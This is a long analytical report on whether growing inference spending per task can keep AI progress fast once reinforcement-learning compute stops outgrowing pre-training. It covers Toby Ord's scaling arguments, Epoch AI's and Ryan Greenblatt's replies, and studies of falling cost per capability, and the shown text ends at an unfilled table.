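# Whether rising inference spending per task can sustain fast AI progress once reinforcement-learning compute stops catching up

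## Background: why RL compute had to slow down, and what spending per task means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer spends computation ("compute") on training, which sets the model's internal numbers, or parameters, and on inference, which means running the finished model. From late 2024 the leading developers increased both, and their models improved quickly. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI, found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability. It attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, which at first used so little compute that developers could increase it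 tenfold in a few months with almost no effect on the overall compute budget. Growth that fast could not last long, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### From pre-training to reasoning models

The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, through the model. The model gets better at predicting what comes next and picks up broad knowledge as it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Everything after pre-training is called post-training.

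Reinforcement learning (RL) is one part of post-training. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In earlier chatbots, the score came mainly from human preferences between answers. Reasoning models depend on problems that a program can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning in advance. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, made the approach famous.

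RL training itself involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce an attempt before it can be scored. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a 2026 study in which the developers of an open model family examine the energy used in their own training, attributes most of the RL stage's chip time and energy to generating attempts.

### One-off costs and running costs

A developer pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all later use. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel sets out the case for brute-force training on this basis, because a wildly inefficient process can still be worthwhile if its cost is spread over billions of sessions. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. If the model handled ten billion tasks, for example, that would be about five cents per task.

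Inference has no such dilution. If a task takes $2 of inference, the ten-billionth user's task takes $2 as well, unless prices fall in the meantime. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), gives a sense of the contrast for the first reasoning models. RL added something like 1% to the cost of training, he writes, while most of the headline results needed around 30 times as much inference at every use. (How much improvement each kind of spending buys is in dispute, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the public data on RL thin.)

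### The parity arithmetic

Set pre-training compute at 100 units, leave it alone, and multiply RL compute by ten.

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 10 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

More generally, if RL makes up a share *s* of total training compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 1 + 9*s*. The top row is roughly where the industry began. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. A developer in that position could raise RL compute tenfold by increasing total training compute 9%. At training-compute parity, where RL uses as much compute as pre-training,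 the same step multiplies the total by 5.5.

Growth in RL compute then has to slow to about the rate of training compute as a whole, which Epoch AI put at roughly fourfold a year in 2025. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, whereas OpenAI made one in about four months between o1 and its successor o3. A developer who froze pre-training and gave RL all the new compute could still raise RL compute sevenfold in the first year after parity and 4.4-fold in the second. Both rates are far below the thousandfold a year that a tenfold increase every four months would require.

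### When RL was due to catch up

Josh You worked out a date in a May 2025 essay for Epoch AI. His evidence for the o1-to-o3 jump was a chart from OpenAI's launch video that plotted scores on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, against training compute. OpenAI didn't say which kind of training compute the chart showed. He inferred that it was RL compute because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's figure, which would be very odd if the figure covered all training.

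That gave him a growth rate. For a starting point, he used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed about as well as o1 and whose developer had published far more. Ege Erdil, also writing for Epoch AI, had estimated its RL stage at 6 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The stage cost about $1 million, generated some 2 trillion tokens and used about 20% as much compute as pre-training the base model. The largest training runs at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps 170 times as much as R1's RL stage. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months while the frontier grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about eleven months. You's own conclusion was that the two would converge by 2026.

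The starting point is uncertain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the RL training of R1-Zero, R1's sibling, at 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier figure, because it covers a different model and measures chip-hours rather than FLOP. The choice between them also matters little for the date of the slowdown, since at such growth rates a starting point five times lower delays it by less than four months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also described RL as still small, writing in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" and that companies were hurrying to scale RL spending up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

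You was less sure what would follow. Developers might run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips. Or better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed. The second possibility weakens any argument that parity will slow progress, because the arithmetic limits RL compute but doesn't directly limit how well developers use it.

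### Whether RL has caught up

The first public sign that RL compute had caught up with pre-training compute came only two months after You's essay. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the two were about the same size. xAI also said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, written for The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo singled out that figure as the most striking of the launch.

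This evidence is one slide, and Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements about Grok 4's training as often vague. The slide's bars may also show chip time rather than FLOP. If so, RL may have used half as much FLOP as pre-training, or less, because chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during RL. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during RL and 15–35% during pre-training. Chip time is the better measure for the budget argument, since that is what the developer pays for.

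The picture is less clear for the companies with the strongest models. Ord guessed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity between RL and pre-training compute but were probably not far off. Epoch AI had written a month earlier that post-training could keep up its pace for not much more than another year. Neither had the companies' own figures, and the three companies still do not publish how the training compute of their current flagship models divides between pre-training and RL. The new evidence in 2026 comes from smaller developers and from an outside estimate for two of the large ones.

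The plainest statement came from Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports a twentyfold increase in RL on an unchanged base model, after which post-training compute exceeded the compute used to pre-train that base. Cursor did not say how big the base model was, and post-training compute can easily exceed pre-training compute if the base is modest. But by May, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company was training a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which is what a developer would do once further RL on the old base required a lot of compute.

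Further from the frontier, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 1.4 million GPU-hours of RL, 17% of the total. Under the formula above, even from that share, a tenfold increase in RL would multiply total compute by 2.5. RL growth therefore becomes constrained well before the two stages use equal compute.

Developers may also have reason to stop before RL dominates training compute. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that RL deserves a growing share as the budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical treatment, finds that the best RL share rises at first and then falls, with pre-training always the largest item. Neither result is much of a guide to models many thousands of times larger, but they make it unsafe to assume that RL will end up dominating.

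The estimate for the large companies suggests the opposite. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute is divided. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share for pre-training falls from 67% to 7%, and the share for post-training with RL rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates.

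Those percentages describe whole companies, and a company's research compute covers much more than one training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final runs of models it released. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A company can therefore devote most of its machines to RL, much of it exploratory, without any single model having reached parity. RL compute is also hard to assign to a single model. In a recipe that Lambert describes as common in 2026, a developer trains several specialist models with RL and then trains one final model to imitate them all. Whether to count the specialists' RL compute toward the final model is a judgment call.

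The company-wide figure may be the more useful of the two for understanding the slowdown. A developer whose final runs take a tenth of its research compute can expand them by moving chips from experiments, though it then runs fewer experiments. It has much less room to expand once RL of all kinds uses 55% of its total compute, owned or rented. Raising RL's share from 5% to 55% increased its compute elevenfold through reallocation alone. From 55%, even stopping all other work, including serving customers, would less than double it. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, the catch-up phase at OpenAI and Anthropic is over or nearly so, regardless of how compute was split within their latest models.

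Pre-training, which competes with RL for chips, has meanwhile started to improve again. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its base models predict held-out text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a November 2026 commentary, describes the series as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and improving markedly since GPT-5.3. Better methods, rather than more compute, could account for some of the gain. But if pre-training runs are growing too, RL compute could stay below pre-training compute for years while growing no faster than the total.

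### Ways to spend more on one task

Inference can grow faster than RL compute because a user can raise it tenfold immediately by changing a setting. In this report, spending per task means the dollar cost of all inference used on one task, including failed attempts.

The simplest way to spend more is to let the model write a longer chain of steps. Cursor charges $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version of Composer 2.5, so a chain of 10,000 tokens costs 2.5 cents and one of 200,000 costs 50 cents. Tool use adds to the cost because a model that searches the web or runs code has to read the results and then write more. Lambert shows figures from one day of RL training at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes and one turn, while the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

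A user can also buy several attempts at the same problem and keep the best answer or the most common one. Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one but can take little longer if they run in parallel. Several agents (copies of a model that act with some independence) can divide a job and check each other's work, though the messages they exchange also cost money. Or the user can switch to a larger model, which costs more per token because each token passes through more parameters. These cost increases multiply, so a model that costs five times as much per token, with reasoning chains four times as long and eight attempts, costs 160 times as much per task.

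Some of this spending buys faster answers rather than better ones. Cursor's faster variant of Composer 2.5 costs six times as much per token as the standard one, and Cursor says the two are equally intelligent.

RL compute for reasoning models increased tenfold several times while adding little to training budgets. It can now grow only about as fast as training compute in general, which depends on the supply of new chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of that supply has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Developers and users could try to keep up the old pace of improvement by spending more on each task instead. This would work only if larger budgets kept producing better results, somebody found those results worth the price and the wait, and there were enough chips. The number of tenfold increases still needed matters a good deal, because each increase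 in spending per task recurs with every use.

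## The view that extra inference is a costly substitute for training

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, has argued in a series of essays that bigger inference budgets are an expensive way to replace the gains that cheap RL used to provide. He thinks most of the improvement credited to RL came from letting models write much longer chains of reasoning. In his view, RL compute yields little improvement for its cost, so once it can no longer grow cheaply, further progress through compute means paying more each time someone uses a model. The main essays date from October 2025 and draw on models released between September 2024 and August 2025, so their numbers cover the first year of reasoning models.

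### What the first reasoning models gained from longer chains

According to Ord, critics including Josh You expected the jump in chain length to happen only once, with later gains coming from RL itself. To measure the contributions of longer chains and RL, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model it probably started from, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The scores and token counts came from Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI.

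Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Sonnet 3.7's results at different thinking budgets fell on a nearly straight line, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points. The base model sat a little below that line. Ord credits RL with this gap, which is the reasoning model's gain over the base model at the same number of tokens. He credits inference with the rest of the improvement, which comes from writing more tokens.

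| Benchmark | Points gained at the same chain length | Points gained from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The gain on MATH required reasoning chains up to 30 times as long, and the gain on GPQA Diamond required more than 10 times as much compute per question. The split between RL and inference is least reliable for Mock AIME, because the base model scored close to zero and a straight-line trend can't continue below that. With S-shaped curves, Ord still found that RL accounted for much less of the gain than inference did.

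Ho and Berg had concluded from the same data that training and thinking time contributed about equally to the gains. They attributed all of Sonnet 3.7's gains with thinking mode off to training. But even with thinking off, the model writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord's method is better on this point because his plot attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to inference.

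Ho and Berg also warn that the pairing of the two models involves some guesswork, since Anthropic has described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking only as an upgraded Sonnet 3.5. But if Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, some of the 6 points on MATH came from those improvements, and RL's direct contribution was even smaller.

I find it harder to accept the word "from" in the table's third column.

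The base model could not have made good use of a chain 30 times as long, so the 28 points required both the RL and the extra tokens. Attributing them to inference makes sense for working out who pays, because the user has to buy those tokens each time. But a developer could not have skipped the RL and kept 82% of the gain. Ord agrees that RL made the longer chains useful.

The split also covers only one step at one company. Ord thought a comparison between successive reasoning models would be more informative, because it would show whether ten times more RL raises the whole line or only extends it. Outsiders lack the data for that comparison because public models differ in many ways besides RL.

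### Two slopes on the o1 charts

Ord drew his evidence on the returns to RL compute from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both show accuracy on AIME rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, one for RL compute and the other for inference compute. Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%.

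On a logarithmic axis, RL's slope is half that of inference, so RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. A 10,000-fold increase in RL therefore matches a 100-fold increase in inference, which is Ord's headline comparison, and a tenfold increase in RL matches about a threefold increase in inference. These figures are rounded. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL, rather than 10,000.

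Ord checked the ratio against later models. The o3 launch chart, which You also used to estimate the growth of RL compute, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. The slope is almost the same as before and continues over a longer range, but this comparison relies on You's inference that the chart's axis measures RL compute. OpenAI's charts also show o1 needing about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as Ord's ratio predicts for a model with a tenth of the RL compute.

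The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker. OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Ord notes that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not published the increase. RL did better than his ratio implies if the increase was only threefold, and worse if GPT-5 also had a better base model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) recommends that evaluators compare model generations over a controlled range of inference compute and with the same test protocol. That would remove one source of confusion here, but not the uncertainty about how OpenAI trained the models.

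Epoch AI's February 2026 reply objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its o1 charts, that the charts contain few points, and that scaling trends often depend on details hidden from outsiders. The missing numbers matter little, because Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) reproduces another OpenAI version of the charts with relative compute marked, and both axes span a factor of about 100. However, the ratio still comes from a handful of points on one contest.

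### Whether better methods can steepen the RL slope

Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the RL slope in 2024 reflected the methods used at the time. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was a tiny part of the training budget, and better algorithms and more varied training problems have probably raised the return since then. Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which a recipe named ScaleRL improves at more than twice the slope of GRPO, an established method. If frontier developers had also doubled their slope, matching 100 times more inference would now take 100 times more RL, rather than Ord's 10,000 times. The experiments show that better methods can steepen the slope, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3 and do not establish how much OpenAI's slope has changed.

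The same experiments contain bad news for RL as well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits each run, for a fixed model and set of problems, with this curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the RL compute spent so far, *M* is the amount at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets the steepness, which is about 2 for ScaleRL. Under the formula, such a run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with only about nine times as much compute. After that, more RL compute adds very little unless the developer changes something else.

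Several changes did raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved. A larger model outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Training with reasoning chains of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. That last result fits Ord's argument well, since the better model also writes longer answers.

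Newer evidence does not settle the shape of the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding. Over the first 200 training steps, a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-curve fitted the results almost equally well. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run flattened, and the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores. These are small models, but if a doubling of compute can show that an apparently straight line was the middle of an S-curve, an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude deserves little confidence.

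Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report that its 2026 model Muse Spark made log-linear gains as RL steps increased. This is useful evidence from a large developer, but it concerns scores on training problems, and it measures training in steps, which can require more compute as training goes on.

That difference between steps and compute may explain part of Ord's shallow slope. He had first linked the slope to his estimate that a model learns less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute from RL as from pre-training. A commenter on his essay pointed out that this inefficiency would flatten RL's curve only if it grew during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same progress, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope.

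Ord accepted the point and suggested that longer chains could make the handicap grow. In DeepSeek's R1 work, chains lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If the compute needed for each training step rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If capability also grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if compute per step stayed constant. Ord called the assumptions "biggish". If the explanation is right, developers could recover some of the loss by controlling chain length during training, but they would give up some of the long chains that made RL so useful.

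### The exchange rate with pre-training

Ord also asked how much RL would equal a jump between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. He relied on two earlier estimates of how training compute trades off against inference, by Jones (2021) and by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI. By his account, both equate 100 times more training compute with about 1,000 times more inference. Combining that rate with the o1 slopes gives the following equivalents. The first two pre-training figures are calculated from the rate.

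| Improvement | Pre-training compute | Inference compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small step | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| AIME from 20% to 80% | 20 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

A million-fold increase is out of reach for a developer already at parity. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Ord calculates that a million times more training compute would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, and using five years of the world's electricity to run them.

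The million is also the least reliable number in his argument, because it comes from multiplying two uncertain exponents. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) describes Jones's work as a study of agents in two-player games, which are very different from language models. Evidence from language models gives the rate some support. The rate implies that 30 times more inference is worth about 10 times more pre-training, and 10 is also Ho and Berg's central estimate for what the early reasoning models gained. But their range runs from 1 to 100, and their figure includes RL's direct contribution.

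Small changes in the exponents have large effects. Ord's figures make RL worse than pre-training by a power of 3, so a GPT generation, which takes 100 times more pre-training compute, would take 100³, or a million, times more RL compute. The commenter who raised the sideways shift guessed at a power of 1.5 to 2, which would require 1,000 to 10,000 times more. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, that increase would take five to seven years, compared with ten years for a million-fold increase and a little over three for a hundredfold increase in pre-training. RL progress slows after parity on any of these figures, but only Ord's make RL look nearly useless as a way to spend new compute.

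### What remains after parity

Ord estimated in late 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He concluded that, with that cheap growth nearly over, inference was the only form of compute scaling left, despite its recurring cost. Epoch AI mainly responds that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly.

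The most contested part of Ord's conclusion is that extra inference gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. Another commenter replied that RL lets a model use more inference before the extra stops helping. Grok 4 had perhaps 10,000 times more RL than an early version of itself. Taken literally, Ord's ratio implies that the early version could match the finished one with 100 times more inference, which the commenter doubted. Ord answered that RL does extend the useful range of inference, and that most of its benefit comes from this, but users still have to pay for the longer chains of reasoning. Epoch AI agrees with him about the cost, and adds that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference.

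These positions are closer than they appear. Extra inference can replace RL only while a model's performance is still rising with inference spending. Once performance levels off, a developer needs a better model before a larger inference budget helps.

How much RL raises the limit on what extra inference can achieve depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. After RL, models usually did better on the first attempt but often solved fewer problems over all 1,024, especially in mathematics. In those cases, RL mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, RL on mathematics also helped the model solve more problems when it had many attempts. First-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from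 34% to 51%. This measure assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt, which is easy for a contest answer and much harder for most office work.

Ord's October essay ended by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He told a commenter that the line came across as stronger than he intended, and the November version says that they "may be losing" that ability.

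The claim also depended on pre-training having stalled, which now looks like its least plausible part, given the recent gains in OpenAI's base models. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models that predicted text better before RL also performed better after the same amount of RL compute. The link became more consistent at larger RL budgets. A developer can therefore raise the return on RL by improving the base model, a one-off cost that Ord leaves out when he presents the choice as one between RL and inference.

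Even if Ord's slopes are right, developers would still have reason to spend on RL. If returns to both are logarithmic and inference has twice the slope, a developer dividing a fixed budget should spend about one dollar on RL for every two on inference. Spending on both would then grow at the same rate as budgets rose, and RL would supply a third of the gains, not counting those from the longer chains of thought it makes possible. Ord's rough figure was 20%, because he assumed that inference would grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as RL. In practice, the best split also depends on how heavily people use the model.

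Inference bills can rise because models are taking on larger tasks, without inference substituting for training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes this from spending more on the same task. A model that uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long costs more per job, but its cost relative to the human's time may not have changed.

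## The view that spending per task can keep rising

Two replies to Ord, both published in February 2026, argue for larger budgets. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that inference spending has grown mostly because models now do bigger tasks, which need not make AI worse value for money. Jean-Stanislas Denain, writing for Epoch AI, argues that capabilities that are expensive when they first appear soon become cheap. If both are right, spending per task can rise for years without making AI too expensive for the work.

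### Larger tasks and larger budgets for the same task

Greenblatt plots a model's time horizon against the budget for a task. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Human labour makes a straight line on this plot by definition, since a job that takes twice as long costs twice the wages. Greenblatt expects a model to start out the same way, using about twice as many tokens for a two-hour job as for a one-hour job. The curve flattens at a task length that depends on how capable the model is, and beyond that point doubling the length takes much more than double the budget.

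The curve flattens more for some kinds of work than for others, and in some areas it may stop rising altogether. Where results are easy to check, as in formal proofs or making software run faster, Greenblatt suggests that every eightfold increase in compute might still double the time horizon.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, a model does the same work for 3% of that (roughly the figure measured for recent frontier models), and the model's curve starts to flatten at eight hours. If Greenblatt's eightfold figure applies after that point, the costs would be as follows.

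| Length of task | Human cost | Model cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $3 | 3% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $24 | 3% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $192 | 12% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $1,536 | 48% |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $12,288 | 192% |

The model's bill rises eightfold from the first row to the second, and eightfold again from the second to the third. Greenblatt counts only the later increase as inference scaling, because he wants to know whether a developer could repeat the gain. Spending can go from 3% of human cost to 100% only once, and beyond that the buyer would do better to hire a person. Going from a one-hour job to an eight-hour job at 3% leaves that percentage unchanged. If the next model's cost stays proportional to job length up to 64 hours, the 64-hour job costs $192 instead of $12,288, which is still 3% of human cost.

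This answers one of Ord's worries, but it depends heavily on the next model being better, because Greenblatt attributes the growth of the straight part of the curve to greater capability. Larger tasks at a constant cost ratio therefore result from progress in training and can't replace it. If that progress slows after parity, the straight part grows more slowly too, and a developer who wants to keep the old pace has to move onto the flat part, where the cost ratio climbs.

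The curve is also a conjecture, which Greenblatt says he drew with made-up data. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from longer straight stretches of the curve. The most likely exception he names is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks some of the key advances let models make good use of far more inference relative to human cost.

Ord replied under Greenblatt's post on the Effective Altruism Forum with curves based on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. He pointed out that in the early part of some curves, task length grows faster than the budget. He estimated by eye that some slopes were 5 or higher on logarithmic axes. At a slope of 5, doubling the budget multiplies the task length by 32. The cost per hour of work falls until the slope drops to 1, which Ord calls the sweet spot,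 and then rises.

Other features of the data were less encouraging. The curves for all but the oldest of OpenAI's models cross, so a newer model can be cheaper at one task length and more expensive at another. Ord also noticed that the sweet spot can become more expensive from one model to the next, even per hour of work. Where that happens, the cost ratio is rising at the model's most economical point, and longer tasks explain only part of the increase in cost.

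Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what an agent has finished when it is stopped early, which can be much less than it could have done if given a small budget from the start. An agent with a large budget may leave an essential part of the job until late, as GPT-5 does, which makes it look useless at low spending. Ord accepted this point. The effect could explain the very steep slopes and perhaps some of the crossings, so neither side yet has a measured version of the curve that Greenblatt drew.

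### How a fixed capability gets cheaper

Denain disagrees with Ord about how long inference costs remain a burden. Ord compared costs on METR's tasks using models that were each the best available at release, so the comparison could not show what the same ability cost a year later.

Several things bring that cost down. Developers make smaller models that match older, larger ones. They also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better serving software gets more tokens out of each chip, and newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

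Denain compares two models on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at a high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the low end of the 5 to 10 times a year that Denain gives as a very rough general rate.

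The model that did the job for less money overall cost nearly three times as much per token, so comparing list prices would have been misleading.

Denain imagines that the first AI able to perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold, the lower end of his range, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000. Either way, the recurring cost Ord describes falls quickly for anyone repeating the task.

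### What the price studies found

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this rate more carefully. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain or lose. The coefficient *c* gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

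| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

The first two rows support Denain. SWE-bench is the closest of the three to paid work, but its main estimate uses 13 data points. The interval includes values below 1, which would mean that repairing software became more expensive at a given score.

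Some of the fall in prices may also come from sources that will run out. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Costs for open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. The AIME figure for all models is about 2.5 times higher, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute that kind of gap to competition squeezing margins, which can continue only until the margins are gone. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which they credit to better algorithms, broadly defined. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their GPQA figure of 3.22 half the weight in a pooled estimate of efficiency progress.

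An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that, on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the price of input tokens at a given score fell almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. The long chains of reasoning that reasoning models produce consist of output tokens, so their cost may fall more slowly than blended prices do.

Epoch AI's larger follow-up study, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, September 2026), found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

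The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. The decline starts at 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, after two years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This supports Denain's argument, because the newest capabilities have the highest inference costs.

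Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation. If it is right, buyers still get the lower price, but the compute needed for each answer falls more slowly than the early price drop suggests. Pplware also reports their warnings that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary noted that finished work also needs retries, checking and human approval, and expected the combined cost to fall much more slowly.

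In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute estimates a much slower decline in the price per token at a constant level of capability. Zhu tracked the posted prices of models across the market and found that this price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. In the central estimate, all of the decline came in 2025, and prices stayed roughly level through the first seven months of 2026.

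This is consistent with the 13-fold figure because Zhu's index tracks price per token and covers expensive models as well as the cheapest. A price per token leaves out savings from shorter answers, which accounted for the whole fall in the FrontierMath example.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. Two of his three indices rose, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logarithms, and the third fell by 0.48, but every uncertainty interval included zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu reported a per-task result in an August version of the study but withdrew it in the November revision. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether completed tasks have become cheaper.

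How soon the price of Denain's $50,000 job falls to $500 depends heavily on the assumed rate of cost decline. If costs fall by a factor of *d* each year, it takes ln(100) / ln(*d*) years.

| Basis of the rate | Yearly fall | Years from $50,000 to $500 |
|---|---|---|
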